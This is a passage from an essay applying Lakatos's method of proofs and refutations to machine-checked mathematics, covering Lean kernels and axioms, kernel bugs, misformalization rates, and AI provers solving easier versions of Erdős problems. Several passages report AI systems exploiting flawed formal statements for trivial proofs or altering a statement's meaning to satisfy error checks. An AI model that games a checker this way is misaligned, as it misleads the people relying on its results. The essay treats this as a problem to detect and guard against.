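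One case can still undercut the evidence for a probability. If a patient's file shows that the clinic records every patient who stops attending as cured, the 90% figure loses its support, whether or not that patient was cured. The reasoner should then ask for a new count.

When terms are vague, people may disagree about whether a case is a counterexample. For example, someone who says that small companies adapt faster than large ones may hear about a slow company with 200 employees. The reasoner should first test the claim on clear cases, such as companies with fewer than 20 employees and those with more than 10,000. If borderline cases matter, it should choose a boundary for a reason unrelated to this company, and state it. Christiano and colleagues similarly count a reporter's answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong, and set borderline cases aside.

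Imagined counterexamples are the hardest to judge. In mathematics, one can often settle whether the imagined object exists. Suppose an objection depends on a convex polyhedron with seven edges. Each edge has two ends and at least three edges meet at every vertex, so there can be at most four vertices. But four vertices can be joined by at most six edges, so no such polyhedron exists.

A story about the world never becomes as precise as a mathematical proof. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes trying to refute a training method by imagining an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. When he filled in the details, he found that the story was impossible, because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full. But the objection needed only an AI whose concepts were very different from ours, which Christiano thinks could happen. An imagined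 counterexample can therefore need repair too, and the reviser should check whether its mistake undermines the objection before dismissing it.

An AI reasoner should list what an imagined counterexample assumes, then add details until it finds a contradiction or has no good reason to expect one. Christiano and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if a vague counterexample can't be made more precise. If the reasoner finds no contradiction, how much the counterexample matters depends on the claim being tested. Christiano treats a story about how a method could fail as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't, which is reasonable when the method is meant to work even in the worst case. The same story is weak evidence against the claim that a method usually works until somebody estimates how often such a situation would arise.

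## What a machine-checked proof settles

If a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof of a mathematical statement, and nothing is wrong with the software or the axioms, then the statement has no counterexamples. By contrast, a critic of an argument about the world can always imagine one more way for it to fail.

### How a proof assistant works

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The definitions fix the meaning of each term, and a statement is a claim made from those terms, which may be false. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but rejects any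 attempt to prove it.

A Lean proof is usually a list of commands such as `omega`, the arithmetic routine in the earlier example about even numbers. Each command runs a program that looks for part of the proof and writes it out in Lean's basic language. A separate program, the kernel, then checks that every step of the written-out proof follows a fixed rule. If `omega` has a bug, the kernel should reject any invalid step it produces. The kernel checks Lean proofs written by a language model in the same way, so nobody needs to trust the model either.

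Isabelle doesn't need to keep the written-out proof because its theorems are a protected kind of data that only the kernel's rules can create. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson explains this design, which goes back to Robin Milner, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean keeps the whole proof, which takes up a lot of memory but lets other programs check it again.

### What the reader still has to trust

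Someone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the axioms, the kernel and whoever ran the check.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. *odd-order*, a project completed in July 2026, proves that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means roughly that one can build it from Abelian groups. Its axiom report looks like this:

```lean
#print axioms OddOrder.feitThompson
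-- 'OddOrder.feitThompson' depends on axioms:
--   [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one. The mathematician Thomas Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that one can translate a logic like Lean's into ordinary set theory with some added assumptions about very large sets. If that logic contained a contradiction, so would the extended set theory.

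If any part of the proof still had the placeholder `sorry`, the list would include `sorryAx`, along with any axioms the author had added. For example, van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, used an axiom called `omitted`, which makes every statement true. This was harmless because the project aimed to state a theorem in Lean and leave out the proofs, but with that axiom Lean would accept a proof of anything.

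Some Lean commands save time by running compiled code and relying on its answer. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean splits text to get a very short bogus proof accepted. The kernel was not at fault, and a proof's axiom list shows whether it depends on compiled code.

Researchers also often assume published results that nobody has formalized yet. Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for formal mathematics, describes several of its 2026 results as verified on this basis. Such an assumption can be false. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* describes how a formalization in geometry exposed an error in a published statement (2026), which the researchers had translated correctly. A false assumption can make the check worthless, because it may contradict something else in the library, and a contradiction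 implies every statement. The researchers later replaced such assumptions, one at a time, with proofs in Lean.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and implies every statement, including the Collatz conjecture itself. The developers had a fix ready an hour after that user's report.

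The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because of a different bug. Paulson knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, and doubts that stored proofs are worth the memory. De Moura thinks independent checking still works, since the disproof needed two separate bugs. The evidence slightly favours de Moura, because nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

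Lean now comes with a kernel called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, provided the set theory is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler could still matter, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into Rust. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

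Running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Why no counterexample can remain

Suppose somebody claims to have found two even integers, x and y, whose sum is odd. The theorem `sum_of_evens` applies to every pair of even integers, so it proves that x + y is even. The supposed counterexample comes with a proof that x + y is not even. Together, the two proofs give a proof of `False`, so either the counterexample contains a mistake or the axioms or the kernel are faulty.

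This argument works for any counterexample whose properties one can prove in Lean. A consistent system could in principle still prove a false statement whose counterexamples it can't verify. But if the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, a theorem holds for every object it covers, including objects nobody can describe.

Most of the responses in Lakatos's classroom therefore no longer apply once Lean has accepted a proof, because there is no counterexample to exclude or reinterpret and no false lemma to turn into a condition. If Delta changes the definition of a polyhedron, he creates a new statement, and Lean has to check the proof again. His classmates can still object that neither definition is what they meant by "polyhedron", but this doesn't make the theorem false as written.

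An accepted theorem can still be worth improving. One can delete a hypothesis and check the proof again. If the proof passes, the theorem didn't need that hypothesis. If it fails, the hypothesis may still be unnecessary, since a different proof might work without it.

### Before, within and after a formal system

Lakatos accepted that formal proofs are reliable in this way. In an essay published after his death, "What does a mathematical proof prove?", he distinguished three kinds of proof:

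- A pre-formal proof, such as Cauchy's proof about polyhedra, comes before anyone has fixed the axioms and definitions. Somebody can always think of a possibility that it overlooked.
- A formal proof is a series of steps within a fixed system, and a machine can check it.
- A post-formal proof is an informal argument about a formal system, for example that the system can't settle some question.

In a passage that Currie quotes, Lakatos compares people who treat informal proofs as incomplete formal ones to early educationalists who saw children as miniature grown-ups and so neglected to study their behaviour. He thought formal proofs were completely reliable, but thought it less certain what they were reliable about.

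Lakatos's categories of proof can now overlap. The proof that con-leche is consistent is post-formal because it is about a formal system, but it is also formal because the official Lean kernel has checked it. Some of the uncertainty Lakatos associated with post-formal proofs remains, because one still has to accept the set theory the proof assumes.

The division also suggests that an AI reasoner should use the method of proofs and refutations before and during formalization, when there are still lemmas to refute and conditions to add.

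### Euler's formula in Mizar and Isabelle

In *Formal Proofs and Refutations*, a 2009 Stanford thesis, Jesse Alama tested Lakatos's ideas by formalizing the theorem Lakatos had written about. Alama used the proof assistant Mizar and followed Poincaré's proof, which the pupil Epsilon presents late in Lakatos's dialogue. The Mizar text fills nearly a hundred pages, about half of them on general facts about vector spaces.

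Poincaré's proof replaces the solid with tables that record which vertices lie on which edges, and which edges lie on which faces. The boundary of a collection of edges consists of the vertices that lie on an odd number of them. A collection with no boundary is a circuit. For example, a closed loop is a circuit because each of its vertices lies on two of its edges. The same idea works for faces, and a collection of vertices is a circuit if it has an even number of members.

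The proof then counts independent circuits, which are circuits that one can't get by combining the others, and counts independent boundaries in the same way. A theorem of linear algebra says that at each level, the number of parts is the number of independent circuits plus the number of independent boundaries that the parts produce one level down. The cube has:

| Parts | Number | Independent circuits | Independent boundaries one level down |
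|---|---|---|---|
| Vertices | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Edges | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Faces | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If circuits and boundaries are the same things, the 7s and 5s cancel in V − E + F = (1 + 7) − (7 + 5) + (5 + 1), leaving 1 + 1 = 2. The formula fails for the picture-frame because some loops of edges around its hole are circuits but not boundaries.

Epsilon's theorem requires every circuit to be a boundary. The proof also needs the converse, that every boundary is a circuit. In particular, the edges around a face must form a closed circuit. Epsilon passes this off as an axiom, so it doesn't appear among the theorem's conditions.

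Alama's formalization exposed the assumption that every boundary is a circuit as a condition that a counterexample can break. A disc with one face, one edge and one vertex has V − E + F = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. In the tables, the edge is the boundary of the face, but it is not a circuit because its own boundary is a single vertex. The disc satisfies Epsilon's stated requirement trivially because it has no circuits other than the empty collection. Similarly, the cylinder satisfied a lemma about diagonals because it has no diagonals.

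Alama's work led to the discovery of a hidden lemma in a proof from Lakatos's own book. Lakatos had thought that only mechanical checking or lucky guessing was possible inside a formalized theory, but Alama concludes that Lakatos's philosophy applies quite naturally to formal mathematics. A defender of Lakatos could reply that the discovery came from translating the proof rather than working inside the system. That may be right, but the translation would not have had to be so exact without Mizar.

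A more recent version, Paulson's Isabelle proof, avoids the problem by covering only convex polytopes, the counterparts of convex polyhedra in any number of dimensions. The equation V − E + F = 2 is the three-dimensional case. Paulson (2026), in *Euler's Polyhedron Formula*, remarks that Lakatos's discussion leaves one "wondering whether the theorem even holds". Paulson adapted the proof from one in the proof assistant HOL Light.

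Paulson's proof uses planes that cut space into cells, which can be solid regions, flat pieces, line segments or points. A cell counts as +1 if its dimension is even and −1 if it is odd. When a new plane cuts through a flat piece, the piece becomes two flat pieces and the line between them, so the total is still 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The total also stays the same when a plane cuts cells of other dimensions. Cauchy's diagonals were meant to do something similar, but they failed on ring-shaped faces. Paulson's proof avoids this problem because its cells are all convex.

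Paulson and Alama proved different theorems, and both are correct. In Lakatos's terms, Paulson's is a strategic withdrawal, while Alama's covers stranger objects but uses a more abstract concept of a polyhedron.

### The errors that formalization has found

Alama also observed that, by 2009, formalization had rarely exposed an "interesting gap", meaning an oversight, ambiguity or error that would change the views of working mathematicians. This counts against Lakatos, because if informal proofs were full of serious holes, people who spelled out every step should have found more of them.

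Georges Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem shows that formalization can lead to discoveries as well as corrections. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. According to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in 2005. In a passage that Alama quotes, Gonthier reports finding "new and rather elegant nuggets of mathematics" because the amount of detail forced him to look for symmetries and simplifications. Alama cautions that a less skilled mathematician, or a simpler proof, might not have led to such discoveries.

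The evidence available in 2009 was also limited. Formalization was slow and laborious. The formal proof of Hales's theorem about packing spheres, for example, took about 20 years of human work. People had good reason to put that effort into famous theorems, whose proofs many experts had already read.

In an exchange with Paulson, a fellow Isabelle user, Manuel Eberl says that formalizing any non-trivial paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and that this is at most a slight exaggeration. He mentions one proof that nobody could easily repair. The solution was to prove a stronger statement, which took a much more complicated proof.

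The largest test came in October 2026, when Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the groups from which one can build every finite group, much as one builds whole numbers from primes. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff directing dozens of AI agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

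Most of the errors the team found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But there were 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. Samoilova (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that these included statements with counterexamples, and that the team had to correct some arguments and develop new ones.

The most serious error was in a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In any group, the elements that commute with a given element *t* of order two (one that undoes itself) form a smaller group. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines the whole group as unbalanced if, for some such *t*, the smaller group has an odd-sized normal subgroup (roughly, a factor) that doesn't lie inside any odd-sized normal subgroup of the whole group.

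For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps form a group. One of them, *t*, swaps cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4. The three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7, counting the one that leaves them in place, form an odd-sized normal subgroup of the elements that commute with *t*. The whole group is simple, so its only odd-sized normal subgroup is the identity, and the group is therefore unbalanced.

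While formalizing a 1986 proof, Axiom Math's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion the proof relied on. In Lakatos's terms, these counterexamples were only local. The company notes that other proofs of the theorem remain valid, so the classification was not in danger. Its mathematicians still needed an argument for their Lean proof, and they developed one from Ronald Solomon's 1976 work. According to Axiom Math, the new argument carefully tracks how the simple pieces of subgroups relate to one another. Omega recommended this kind of repair, in which a new proof is found for the old theorem.

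Alama's observation still holds up fairly well. Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages, and none of them overturned the classification. But a long proof can contain several interesting gaps even if such gaps are rare, and the error in the 1986 proof apparently remained for forty years in one of the most important theorems in mathematics.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has so far produced no comparable correction. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of the proof with the papers it draws on. None of the differences established an error in the literature. But some of the Lean results cover only the special case the proof needs, so checking them doesn't test the more general published versions.

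A formalization can also leave an error in the original argument unnoticed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI can change an argument while translating it into Lean, so an accepted translation doesn't show that the original argument was correct. A team that wants to learn about errors in the literature should have its AI agents record every change they make to a published argument, even those that seem minor.

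### When a check fails

Before Lean accepts a proof, it usually rejects many drafts. *AIProver* (2026), for instance, is an AI system that formalizes research mathematics, and its agents can call up Lean's error messages and see what remains to be proved at any point. These messages are useful, but they provide less information than a counterexample. Here is an attempt to prove that every prime is odd:

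```lean
theorem prime_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : Odd p := by
  apply hp.odd_of_ne_two
```

The last line uses a library theorem that every prime other than 2 is odd. Lean rejects the proof and displays the remaining goal, `p ≠ 2`. This means only that the proof hasn't established the goal. A person can see that the goal is false for p = 2, and that 2 is a counterexample to the whole theorem.

If the theorem had the extra hypothesis `p > 2`, the same command would leave the same goal, but the goal would be true and the command `omega` would finish the proof. So the remaining goal alone doesn't show whether the theorem is false or the proof is just incomplete.

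A check can also fail because a routine is too weak. `omega` can't prove that n × n is never negative for an integer n, because it doesn't handle products of variables. The claim is true, and Lean's library already contains a proof. Other failures come from a misspelled name or a time limit. When `omega` fails, it may list conditions that "a possible counterexample" would satisfy, even when no counterexample exists.

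The number 2 permanently refutes "every prime is odd." Lean can check that 2 is prime and not odd, and whoever revises the claim can test the next version against 2.

An AI reasoner should therefore not narrow a theorem just because a check has failed, as TM did when Otter ran out of time. It should first try to prove the remaining goal another way and look for a case that satisfies all the known facts but not the goal. If it finds such a case, it can use Lakatos's method to decide whether to change the step or the theorem. If both attempts fail, the step stays open.

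Axiom Math's counterexamples were valuable because they showed that the assertion in the 1986 proof was false. Failed checks alone would have left open the possibility that the assertion was true and the agents just hadn't found a proof, so they might have kept trying to prove it.

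## When the formal statement is not the intended one

A proof assistant can check whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement means what the author intended. A formal statement that differs from the intended one in a way that matters is called a misformalization. A correct proof of it can leave the original question open.

### Are Epsilon's polyhedra still polyhedra?

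In the second chapter of Lakatos's book, Epsilon presents Poincaré's proof, which replaces a polyhedron with tables of its vertices, edges and faces. Alpha asks whether this "was a true translation" of the word "polyhedron". The Teacher thinks the certainty of the proof depends on the answer. Alpha is raising the translation problem, which is whether a formal statement means the same thing as the informal one.

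Gamma objects that Epsilon's definition allows vertices, edges and faces in any arrangement, so a flat polygon counts as a polyhedron, even with a loose edge sticking out of it. Alama offers a "polyhedron" with no vertices, edges or faces, for which V − E + F = 0. The theorem therefore needs further conditions to exclude such objects.

Epsilon is willing to say that he creates a new meaning instead of translating the old one. Alpha replies that the class may then lose its original problem without having solved it. He thinks a definition may change a concept but has to preserve the relevant parts of the old meaning.

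Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a translation does this. Steinitz showed that a network of four or more vertices belongs to a convex polyhedron exactly when one can draw it on a flat sheet without crossings and it stays in one piece after any two vertices are removed. For convex solids, one can therefore recover the solid from its tables. The theorem doesn't help with the urchin, because people already disagreed about whether it was a polyhedron before anyone wrote down a table.

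Alama thinks that translation is rarely this hard. A formal proof that 4 is even is about the number 4 only if we accept that 1 + (1 + (1 + 1)) stands for 4, and that "there is a k for which (1 + 1) × k equals it" expresses evenness. Alama calls such links coordination principles. They aren't part of the proof and could be false, but nobody seriously doubts these two. The link is about as secure for groups, because a group is by definition anything that satisfies the axioms. On this view, polyhedra are an unusually bad case, and any content that is lost is usually lost before anyone starts formalizing.

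That was in 2009, when anyone formalizing a theorem had to spend a long time with its definitions. AI systems now translate statements quickly, using libraries that other people wrote, and can make mistakes even in elementary arithmetic.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

Suppose an AI system has to translate the claim that if you subtract 1 from a number and then add 1, you get the number back. It writes:

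```lean
theorem sub_then_add (n : ℕ) : (n - 1) + 1 = n := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers, ℕ, stops at zero. So 0 − 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1. The version for integers is true, and `omega` proves it:

```lean
theorem sub_then_add_int (n : ℤ) : (n - 1) + 1 = n := by
  omega
```

The counterexample n = 0 refutes only the formal translation of the claim, because 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 in ordinary arithmetic. A reviser who overlooked this might keep ℕ and add the condition n ≥ 1, which gives a true theorem that needlessly excludes 0. Before narrowing a claim, the reviser should restate the counterexample in ordinary language and check whether it still refutes the claim.

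The same convention can also make a false claim provable. In Lean, a − b ≥ 0 is a theorem about all natural numbers a and b, although 3 − 5 is negative in ordinary arithmetic. This is the more dangerous error, because a search for counterexamples in Lean will find nothing. Division causes a similar problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems that Google DeepMind publishes in Lean, gives the example of 1/2 × 2. The answer is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0.

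Lakatos later argued, in the essay *A Renaissance of Empiricism in the Recent Philosophy of Mathematics?*, that this kind of conflict can refute a formal theory. He called an informal theorem a "heuristic falsifier" when it contradicts a theorem of a formal theory intended to capture that piece of mathematics. The formal theory may still be consistent. Lean's theorems about subtraction on ℕ, for example, are correct for the operation Lean defines, but that operation is not ordinary subtraction. Lakatos didn't regard such a refutation as final, since the informal theorem might itself be wrong.

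*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. A textbook exercise is to prove that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Lean's library defines an inverse for every matrix and sets it to the zero matrix when no actual inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions in the AI's Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, so even a careful reader can miss such an error.

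### Erdős problems that were easier than intended

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in his papers, and AI systems have attempted many of them in Lean. Several apparent solutions were to an easier problem than the one he intended.

In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 within hours. The problem starts with a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1 (here, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

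This is easy if we allow d⁰ = 1 for each base. The available powers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If x is the next number in the list, the earlier powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the earlier numbers add up to at least x − 1. Brown's criterion then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, doesn't allow the 1s.

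In the online thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős posed in two collections in 1997. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. If there was a mistake, it was in the original wording. The Lean statement had a separate flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it.

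Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, calling the Lean version "a strengthening of" the conjecture on Bloom's website, and Tao calling it a "weaker version of the problem". Both can be right, because Alexeev was comparing the Lean version with the wording on the website and Tao was comparing it with the harder problem.

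Problem 728 was also badly worded at the source. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For a small ε > 0 and any constant C, Erdős asked for numbers a, b and n such that a and b are larger than εn, a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. As worded, the problem is solved by taking a = b = n for a large enough n. Both products are then n! × n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is far more than C log n. The interesting question also requires that a + b exceed n by no more than a slightly larger multiple of log n.

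GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved a version with limits on both sides. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system autonomously. The trivial solution led to a better problem, much as the nested cubes led to a better version of Euler's conjecture.

The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting a mistake in the formalization. For problem 918, the mistake came from the literature. The problem is to find an infinite graph whose smaller parts need "at most" a certain infinite number of colours, but a later paper by Erdős left out "at most". AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, then found a trivial solution to a draft formalization without those words.

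### How often the meaning changes

The Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 misformalizations:

| Cause | Corrections | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Lean syntax, such as misplaced brackets | 9 | Formal version |
| Lean's types and operations, such as subtraction on ℕ | 103 | Formal version |
| A wrong or missing hypothesis, quantifier or connective | 140 | Formal version |
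| A convention the source didn't spell out | 23 | Partly the source |
| An error introduced when someone repeated the problem | 15 | Source |
| A mathematical error in the problem itself (728) | 1 | Source |

The formal version was at fault in 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. This counts against Alama's view that most of the loss happens before formalization. However, the figures cover only errors that somebody noticed and fixed, and a Lean expert who doesn't know the field will find a mistake in the source harder to fix than one in the formal version.

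To estimate the error rate, the maintainers checked a sample of 100 statements, all of them solved problems or supporting facts, and found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. The check may have missed others. Most of the translations were sound, as Alama would expect, but a reader who trusted all of them would have been wrong about at least 14.

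Zhang and colleagues tested AI translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well-formed statements. Human reviewers found that at least 54 of these, or 27%, didn't mean what the textbook meant.

The error messages were partly responsible. In a comparison of different sets of tools, access to these messages raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed two AI judges' check of their meaning. A model told only that its statement is malformed can respond by writing one with a different meaning.

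Newer models do much better. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 of these translations. Two other AI runs, which could check details in Lean, reviewed those 54 and found real translation errors in only four. The full error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

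One should expect the false alarms when a translator improves and its judge doesn't. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and overlooks 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its objections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% are correct. A reviser who trusted the judge would then mostly change faithful statements. The Teacher's rule about suspicion helps here too, by requiring a critic who calls a translation unfaithful to produce a case on which it disagrees with the original.

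### Testing a formal statement

A person or an AI reasoner can look for such cases systematically:

1. Fix the statement before anyone looks for a proof, and don't let the prover change it.
2. Try to disprove it. If that works, put the counterexample back into ordinary language.
3. Test each definition on objects that should satisfy it and on objects that shouldn't.
4. Prove consequences that ought to follow, and check that unwanted ones don't.
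5. Have somebody else translate the same text independently, and compare the results.

Keeping the statement fixed matters because a system that writes both the statement and the proof can make its task easier by changing the statement. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that forbid an AI system from weakening a hypothesis, proving a lesser corollary instead, or choosing definitions that leave nothing to prove. The last is Alpha's Perfect Definition again. If the honest statement is too hard to prove, the system must leave the proof unfinished, marked with `sorry`, rather than prove a dishonest one.

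It is safer still if other people wrote the statement before the result was found. The Formal Conjectures collection already contained a Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture when the counterexample appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the result.

For the second step, the tools nitpick (in Isabelle) and plausible (in Lean) search for counterexamples automatically. Li and colleagues also used their trained models to check automatic translations. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the whole Formal Conjectures collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations. A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem therefore deserves as much suspicion as a surprising disproof.

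Testing a definition on particular objects finds errors that are hard to see by reading it. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, including powers above the polynomial's degree, where the coefficient is 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial qualified, and any theorem about "all such polynomials" would have been vacuously true. Trying the definition on 1 + x would have exposed the error. More than a third of the collection now consists of tests and basic facts about its definitions.

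Lakatos's classroom supplies a ready set of tests for anyone who wants to define "polyhedron" and then prove Euler's formula under further conditions:

| Test object | V − E + F | Is it a polyhedron? | Should it meet the theorem's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cube with one face pushed in to a point | 2 | Yes | Yes, unless the theorem is only about convex solids |
| Picture-frame | 0 | Yes | No |
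| Flat triangle | 1 | No | No |
| No vertices, edges or faces | 0 | No | No |
| Urchin | −6 | Disputed | No |

A definition is useless if it excludes the cube and too broad if it includes the flat triangle. The disc that exposed Alama's missing condition should also be a test case. There is no agreed answer for the urchin, so the author has to choose one and record it. If a definition fails a test, the author should look for the general reason, since a clause that excludes only the flat triangle would be monster-barring.

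In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) automate the fourth step. Their program generates statements that should or shouldn't follow from the original text, and then tests whether they follow from the Lean version. The statements that should follow reveal when the Lean version is too weak. If the author meant all convex polyhedra but the Lean theorem covers only prisms, Euler's formula for pyramids doesn't follow from it. A Lean theorem about all polyhedra would be too strong, and the test would detect this because the theorem also implies the formula for the picture-frame, which shouldn't follow. On a benchmark with labelled changes of meaning, the method found 89.6% of the altered statements, compared with 63.3% for an AI judge, and raised false alarms for 3.0% of the others.

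The logical catch in this method is that any two theorems proved in Lean trivially imply each other, because one can prove each without using the other. In this sense Euler's formula is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A test of what follows from a true statement is therefore informative only if the prover can't prove the consequence without that statement, or if somebody checks that the proof really uses it. Mohammad and Sheikh's 30-second limit on each proof helps, but a stronger prover could make their test less informative. Definitions don't have this problem, because one can ask whether exactly the same objects satisfy both versions.

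In their comparison of separate translations, Zhang and colleagues did require each proof to use the statement it started from. Of 183 pairs of translations that had passed the judges' check, Lean confirmed that 113 were equivalent, including 67 whose wording differed. The search found no proof within its limits for the other 70, so they may or may not be equivalent. When two translations are not equivalent, the next step is to find an object that satisfies only one of them and ask which one the author meant.

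This is the method of proofs and refutations applied to definitions. The conjecture is that the formal term covers exactly what the informal one did, and Alama's coordination principles are its lemmas. In the subtraction example, the hidden lemma was that Lean's minus sign on ℕ means ordinary subtraction. The case n = 0 refutes that lemma, and changing ℕ to ℤ replaces it with one that holds.

As with any search for counterexamples, passing the tests doesn't prove that a translation is right. If a model wrongly treats an "increasing" sequence as one that may contain equal neighbours, it will probably make the same mistake in the theorem, the tests and a second translation. Mohammad and Sheikh admit that their method can't detect what they call convention drift, in which the formal version follows a different convention from the text but gives the same answer to every test.

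These tests also do not show whether a faithful statement was worth proving. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Joseph Myers considers 200 AI solutions, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. He thinks formalization can help separate the two groups but cannot help decide whether the correct solutions proved anything interesting.

The tests also can't correct the original wording. For problem 124, comparing the Lean statement with a second translation might have exposed the extra hypothesis. But even a Lean statement that matched Erdős's 1997 wording exactly might not have expressed the problem he had in mind, and somebody had to know the 1996 paper to suspect that.

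## Proofs that no human critic has read

The pupils in Lakatos's classroom can repair Cauchy's proof about polyhedra because they understand it, just as Seidel understood Cauchy's proof about sums of continuous functions well enough to repair it. Both repairs required someone who could tell which idea had failed and how to change it.

A proof that Lean has accepted has no failed step to repair. People still read correct proofs to simplify them, find out which conditions matter and use the same ideas elsewhere. By late 2026, AI systems were producing correct proofs much faster than anyone could read them.

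### Two releases in autumn 2026

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems in total, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof may contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

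The manuscripts list "OpenAI" as their author. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this highly unusual. It also leaves critics with no particular person to send an objection to.

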